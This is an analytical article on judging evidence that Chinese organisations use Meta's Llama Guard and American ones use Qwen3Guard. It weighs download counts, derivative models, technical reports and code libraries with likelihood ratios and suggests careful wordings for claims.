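The counts in the table below come from Meta's page for Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen's page for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, the smallest generative version. Other accounts have uploaded quantized copies of both models. For example, QuantFactory and Hayanie have each uploaded a copy of the Qwen model under the name *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B |
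| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the counts | 3 June 2026 at the latest | 11 June 2026 |
| Downloads in the last 30 days | 61,673 | 1,334,225 |
| Adapters | 2 | No figure |
| Fine-tunes | 5 | No figure |
| Quantizations | 15 | No figure |
| Identifiable uploaders of copies | QuantFactory, tensorblock, taozi555 | QuantFactory, Hayanie |

"No figure" means that the number is unknown, not zero, and this applies to downloads too. The page for hxz-sec's guard model, *ProbGuard-8b*, shows a dash and a note that Hugging Face doesn't track its downloads. Recording that dash as a zero in a spreadsheet would suggest, without evidence, that nobody uses the model.

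Some other numbers on these pages are easy to misread. Five models are fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3, and Meta's page lists them further down. The "1801" beside the word "Finetuned" is the number of models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, including Llama Guard 3.

The page also lists 42 Spaces, which are apps hosted on Hugging Face, as "using" Llama Guard 3. It names eight of them. Judging by their names, five quantize models, one displays download statistics for Meta's models, one benchmarks guard models and one demonstrates a rival guard model. None of the eight looks like a chatbot that filters its messages with Llama Guard 3. They are probably listed because their code includes the model's name.

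The Qwen3Guard download count seems to change quickly. If PromptLayer's figure of 3.1 million from June 2026 was the total since September, about 43% of those downloads came in the 30 days to 11 June, at nearly six times the earlier monthly average. If it was a 30-day count from another day in June, the count more than doubled or more than halved within weeks. Either would be surprising for a stable group of users. A few busy automated systems, or one popular program that started loading the model by default, could cause such a jump.

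### What can be corrected

An outsider can correct very little in a download count, because removing repeated requests requires information about individual users and removing spikes requires a daily history. An outsider can, however, work out how few users would be enough to produce the count. Lab A, which starts 64 processes a day, adds 1,920 downloads a month. Thirty-two labs like it would account for almost all of Llama Guard 3's downloads, and about 695 would account for Qwen3Guard's.

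The other option is to compare each model with a guard model of similar size and age. Google's *shieldgemma-9b* is a good match for Llama Guard 3 8B and came out in the same month. The nearest match for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B is Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, which is close in size but a year older.

| Guard model | Parameters | Published | Downloads in 30 days | Date of the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
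| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | July 2024 | 61,673 | 3 June 2026 at the latest |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9 billion | July 2024 | 2,318 | 8 September 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.6 billion | September 2025 | 1,334,225 | 11 June 2026 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.1 billion | September 2024 | 44,291 | 3 June 2026 at the latest |

Llama Guard 3 8B has about 27 times as many downloads as ShieldGemma 9B. Users of both models have to log in and accept conditions, so that requirement is unlikely to explain the gap. The counts were taken three months apart, which might explain some of it. Llama Guard 3 is probably more widely used than ShieldGemma, or at least more software loads it, but the counts don't show anything about use in China.

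Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B has about 30 times as many downloads as Llama Guard 3 1B, but this comparison is weaker because Meta's model is older and, unlike Qwen's, requires users to fill in an access form before downloading it. A fairer test would use the count for Llama Guard 3 1B from June 2025, when it was as old as Qwen3Guard was in June 2026.

Qwen3Guard's lead over Meta's models in downloads depends heavily on which pages we include. Comparing only the two models in the claims gives a lead of 22 to 1. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* has another 154,991 downloads, and counting all three Meta models shrinks the lead to about 5 to 1. Adding Qwen's five other models would widen it again. All of these ratios are based on requests from the whole world, so none helps us assess either claim.

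### Who made the derivatives

Llama Guard 3 8B has 22 declared derivatives, of which 15 are quantizations. tensorblock's page already showed 15 quantizations in April 2025, so that number hadn't grown in more than a year, unless deletions offset new copies.

The people who made these copies may not use the model. The account aashish1904 uploaded QuantFactory's copy of Llama Guard 3, and the same name appears on QuantFactory's copy of Qwen3Guard, as we would expect from someone who converts many popular models. Few people seem to download such copies. Hayanie's copy had six downloads in the month to 3 September 2026, and ShahzebKhoso's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B - GGUF Quantized Versions* had 153 in a month. We also can't tell the uploaders' countries from their account names.

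The two adapters and five fine-tunes of Llama Guard 3 deserve more attention. A researcher could read all seven model pages in an afternoon, look for any mention of an employer, a paper or a city, and check the declared parent models.

A model with more downloads doesn't necessarily have more derivatives to check. Llama Guard 4 has 2.5 times as many downloads as Llama Guard 3 8B, but its model tree lists only one quantization.

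### Organisations that name the tool

The best direct evidence of Chinese use is the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, in which Alibaba compares its own model with Llama Guard 3 and 4. The comparison counts as use in research, unless Alibaba took the scores from an earlier paper. It isn't evidence that Alibaba uses Llama Guard to filter anything.

The first claim is plural, so it needs evidence of use by a second organisation. *YuFeng-XGuard* also gives a score for Llama Guard 4, but a researcher would have to check its authors' affiliations before counting it, because two papers from the same company would prove use by only one organisation. ggg_0963 posted a test on a Huawei chip, which shows that somebody tried Llama Guard 3 but not for which organisation.

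The Chinese documentation for PaddleNLP, Baidu's library for language models, has a page for Llama Guard 3 8B that reproduces Meta's licence. This is weaker evidence, because a script could have generated the page from Meta's model card. At most it suggests that Baidu fetched the model so that others could use it.

Evidence of American use of Qwen3Guard includes any-guardrail, a code library from Mozilla.ai, a start-up founded by the American non-profit Mozilla. The library gives programmers one way to call many guard models. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, the library converts the model's labels into risk scores of 0 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 1 for "unsafe". It rejects the message if it can't find a label in the model's answer.

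The page is good evidence that somebody at Mozilla.ai ran Qwen3Guard to get this working, but not proof, because a programmer could have adapted the example code for extracting labels on Qwen's own page without running the model. The page also doesn't show that Mozilla.ai filters its own messages with Qwen3Guard. The same library supports Llama Guard, and Mozilla.ai may have added Qwen3Guard because supporting more models makes the library more useful.

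The library loads Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B unless the programmer chooses another size. Programs that use the library could therefore add to that model's download count even if nobody compared the sizes. The share of the 1.3 million downloads that came from this default is unknown.

vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, a guide to running the largest generative version on a server, is harder to use as evidence of American uptake. Programmers from many countries contribute to vLLM, and the makers of a model sometimes write such guides themselves. If someone at Alibaba wrote this one, it would be a Chinese company explaining its own tool.

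None of this evidence identifies a company that runs the other country's guard model in a product. Such companies are easier to find for Llama Guard, because its licence requires a "Built with Llama" notice. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so if a Chinese developer trains a new filter on labels from Llama Guard 3 and releases it, the filter's name must begin with "Llama". Searching for such names could reveal this use, which leaves no link in a model tree.

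There is no equivalent search for Qwen3Guard, because Qwen released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require a notice on a product's website. An American company could filter every message with Qwen3Guard and comply with the licence without telling anyone. Finding nothing for either model would therefore be weak evidence against Chinese use of Llama Guard and almost no evidence against American use of Qwen3Guard.

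### How much an observation should change our minds

We can compare these pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

LR = P(observation | claim true) / P(observation | claim false)

To use the ratio, we express our belief as odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. We then multiply:

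odds after = odds before × LR

and turn the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

Take the claim that at least one American company runs Qwen3Guard in a product. Suppose the chance of a high worldwide download count is 55% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. The chances are close because users in other countries and automated systems could produce a high count without any American company. The ratio is 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1. Starting from even odds, the probability rises to

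1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 52%.

Now suppose a researcher finds Qwen3Guard in the published code of an American company's own product. Most companies keep such code private, so the chance of finding this might be only 20% even if the claim is true. But if the claim is false, it might be 1%, since the code could be left over from a trial that the company abandoned. The ratio is 20, and the probability rises to

20 / 21 ≈ 95%.

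The ratios in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

| Observation | Ratio | Probability if we start at 50% | Probability if we start at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High worldwide download count | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| Named use in an organisation's own code | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| Low worldwide download count | 0.9 | 47% | 9% |
| Search for named use finds nothing | 0.81 | 45% | 8% |

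The last two rows follow from the same assumptions. If the chance of a high count is 55% when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, the chances of a low count are 45% and 50%, a ratio of 0.9. The search finds nothing 80% of the time if the claim is true and 99% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 0.81. Finding a named use is strong evidence for the claim, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because the search would miss most real users anyway.

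There are also reasons to assign a starting probability below 50% to the claim that a Chinese company filters its customers' messages with Llama Guard 3. Chinese isn't among the eight languages Meta lists as supported, while Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects. Meta's licence also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out to ask for separate permission. That would include Tencent, whose messaging app WeChat has over a billion users. Smaller Chinese companies that serve customers abroad have better reasons to choose Llama Guard.

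An observation can have a high ratio for one version of a claim and a low one for another. Alibaba's comparison with Llama Guard is very strong evidence that a Chinese organisation has used the model in research. The ratio is close to 1 for the claim that a Chinese company runs it in a product, because Llama Guard is a standard point of comparison and Alibaba would probably have included it either way. Mozilla.ai's library is likewise strong evidence that an American organisation has tried Qwen3Guard, but weak evidence that any American company has deployed it. The ratio of 20 applies only to code in which an organisation uses the tool for its own work.

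### Signals that share a cause

We can multiply two ratios only if the observations are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and public counters often aren't. Suppose Alibaba announces a new guard model, and news coverage around the world sends people to its pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, so downloads and stars both jump. If each jump on its own had a ratio of 1.5, multiplying them would give 2.25 and a probability of 69%.

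But the launch would have raised the stars anyway. The correct ratio for both observations is

LR(downloads and stars) = LR(downloads) × LR(stars, given the downloads).

If stars always rise when a launch raises downloads, they are no more likely to rise when the claim is true than when it is false. The second factor is then 1, so the combined ratio stays at 1.5 and the probability is 60%.

The error from treating counters as independent grows with the number of counters. Qwen3Guard has six pages on Hugging Face. If all six had high counts and we gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.1, multiplying the ratios would give 1.77 and raise the probability from 50% to 64%. But the same launch and the same automated systems could be behind all six counts, so the right answer may still be close to the 52% we would get from one page.

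Other shared causes are less obvious. PromptLayer's figure of 3.1 million downloads comes from Hugging Face's counter, so it doesn't confirm the figure on Qwen's page. Mozilla.ai's library may have raised the downloads of Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, in which case the library's use of the model and the download count aren't independent evidence. Five papers that copy Llama Guard's score from one earlier paper show only that one team ran the model.

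Before multiplying, it helps to ask whether one event could have produced both observations. A fine-tune from a university in Beijing and a bug report from an unrelated company in Shenzhen would probably have separate causes.

### Why a low count doesn't show that nobody uses a tool

A tool's download count doesn't include use through saved copies, ModelScope or hosted services. Meta's *llama-guard-4-12b* page on the hosting service Replicate showed 76,900 runs of Llama Guard 4 in June 2026. One busy chatbot could produce that many in a day, so the figure doesn't show how many customers made those runs. It is much smaller than the 154,991 downloads Hugging Face had counted in a single month, but there are other hosts, and most companies that download the model probably run it on their own machines.

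A low count would be stronger evidence of low use if we knew that nearly all of a tool's users often downloaded it from Hugging Face. China's block on Hugging Face makes that unlikely for Chinese users of Llama Guard.

### What each kind of evidence lets a writer say

The evidence supports a narrower version of each claim. The first becomes "In a 2025 report on its own guard model, Alibaba compared it with Llama Guard 3 and 4." The second becomes "Mozilla.ai, a start-up founded by the American non-profit Mozilla, has added support for Qwen3Guard to its code library." Neither version relies on a download count.

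The table gives wordings for these and other kinds of evidence. Examples with a "Company X" are imaginary.

| Evidence | Permitted | Not permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High worldwide download count | "Hugging Face counted 1,334,225 downloads of Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B in the 30 days to 11 June 2026." | "Qwen3Guard has 1.3 million users" or "American developers use Qwen3Guard." |
| Much higher count than a similar guard model | "Llama Guard 3 8B had about 27 times as many monthly downloads as ShieldGemma 9B, on dates about three months apart." | "Llama Guard 3 has 27 times as many users" or "Chinese developers prefer Llama Guard." |
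| Low count, or none | "Hugging Face counted few downloads" or "Hugging Face doesn't track this model's downloads." | "Nobody in China uses it." Saved copies, ModelScope and hosted services can all leave the count unchanged. |
| Quantized copy from an account that converts many models | "QuantFactory offers a smaller copy of Qwen3Guard." | "QuantFactory has adopted Qwen3Guard." |
| Fine-tune from a named organisation, with its parent checked | "Company X in Hangzhou has adapted Llama Guard 3." | "Company X filters its customers' messages with Llama Guard 3." |
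| Comparison in a technical report | "Alibaba compared its guard model with Llama Guard 3 and 4." | "Alibaba relies on Llama Guard." |
| Support in a code library | "Programmers can call Qwen3Guard through Mozilla.ai's library." | "Mozilla.ai's customers use Qwen3Guard." |
| Runs on a hosting service | "Replicate had recorded 76,900 runs of Llama Guard 4 by June 2026." | Any statement about the number of customers or their countries |
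| Named use in the code or documentation of a company's own product | "Company X's product called Qwen3Guard in the version of June 2026." | "American companies depend on Qwen3Guard." |
| Search that finds no named user | "A search of these sources on this date found no Chinese company that names Llama Guard in a product." | "No Chinese company runs Llama Guard in a product." |
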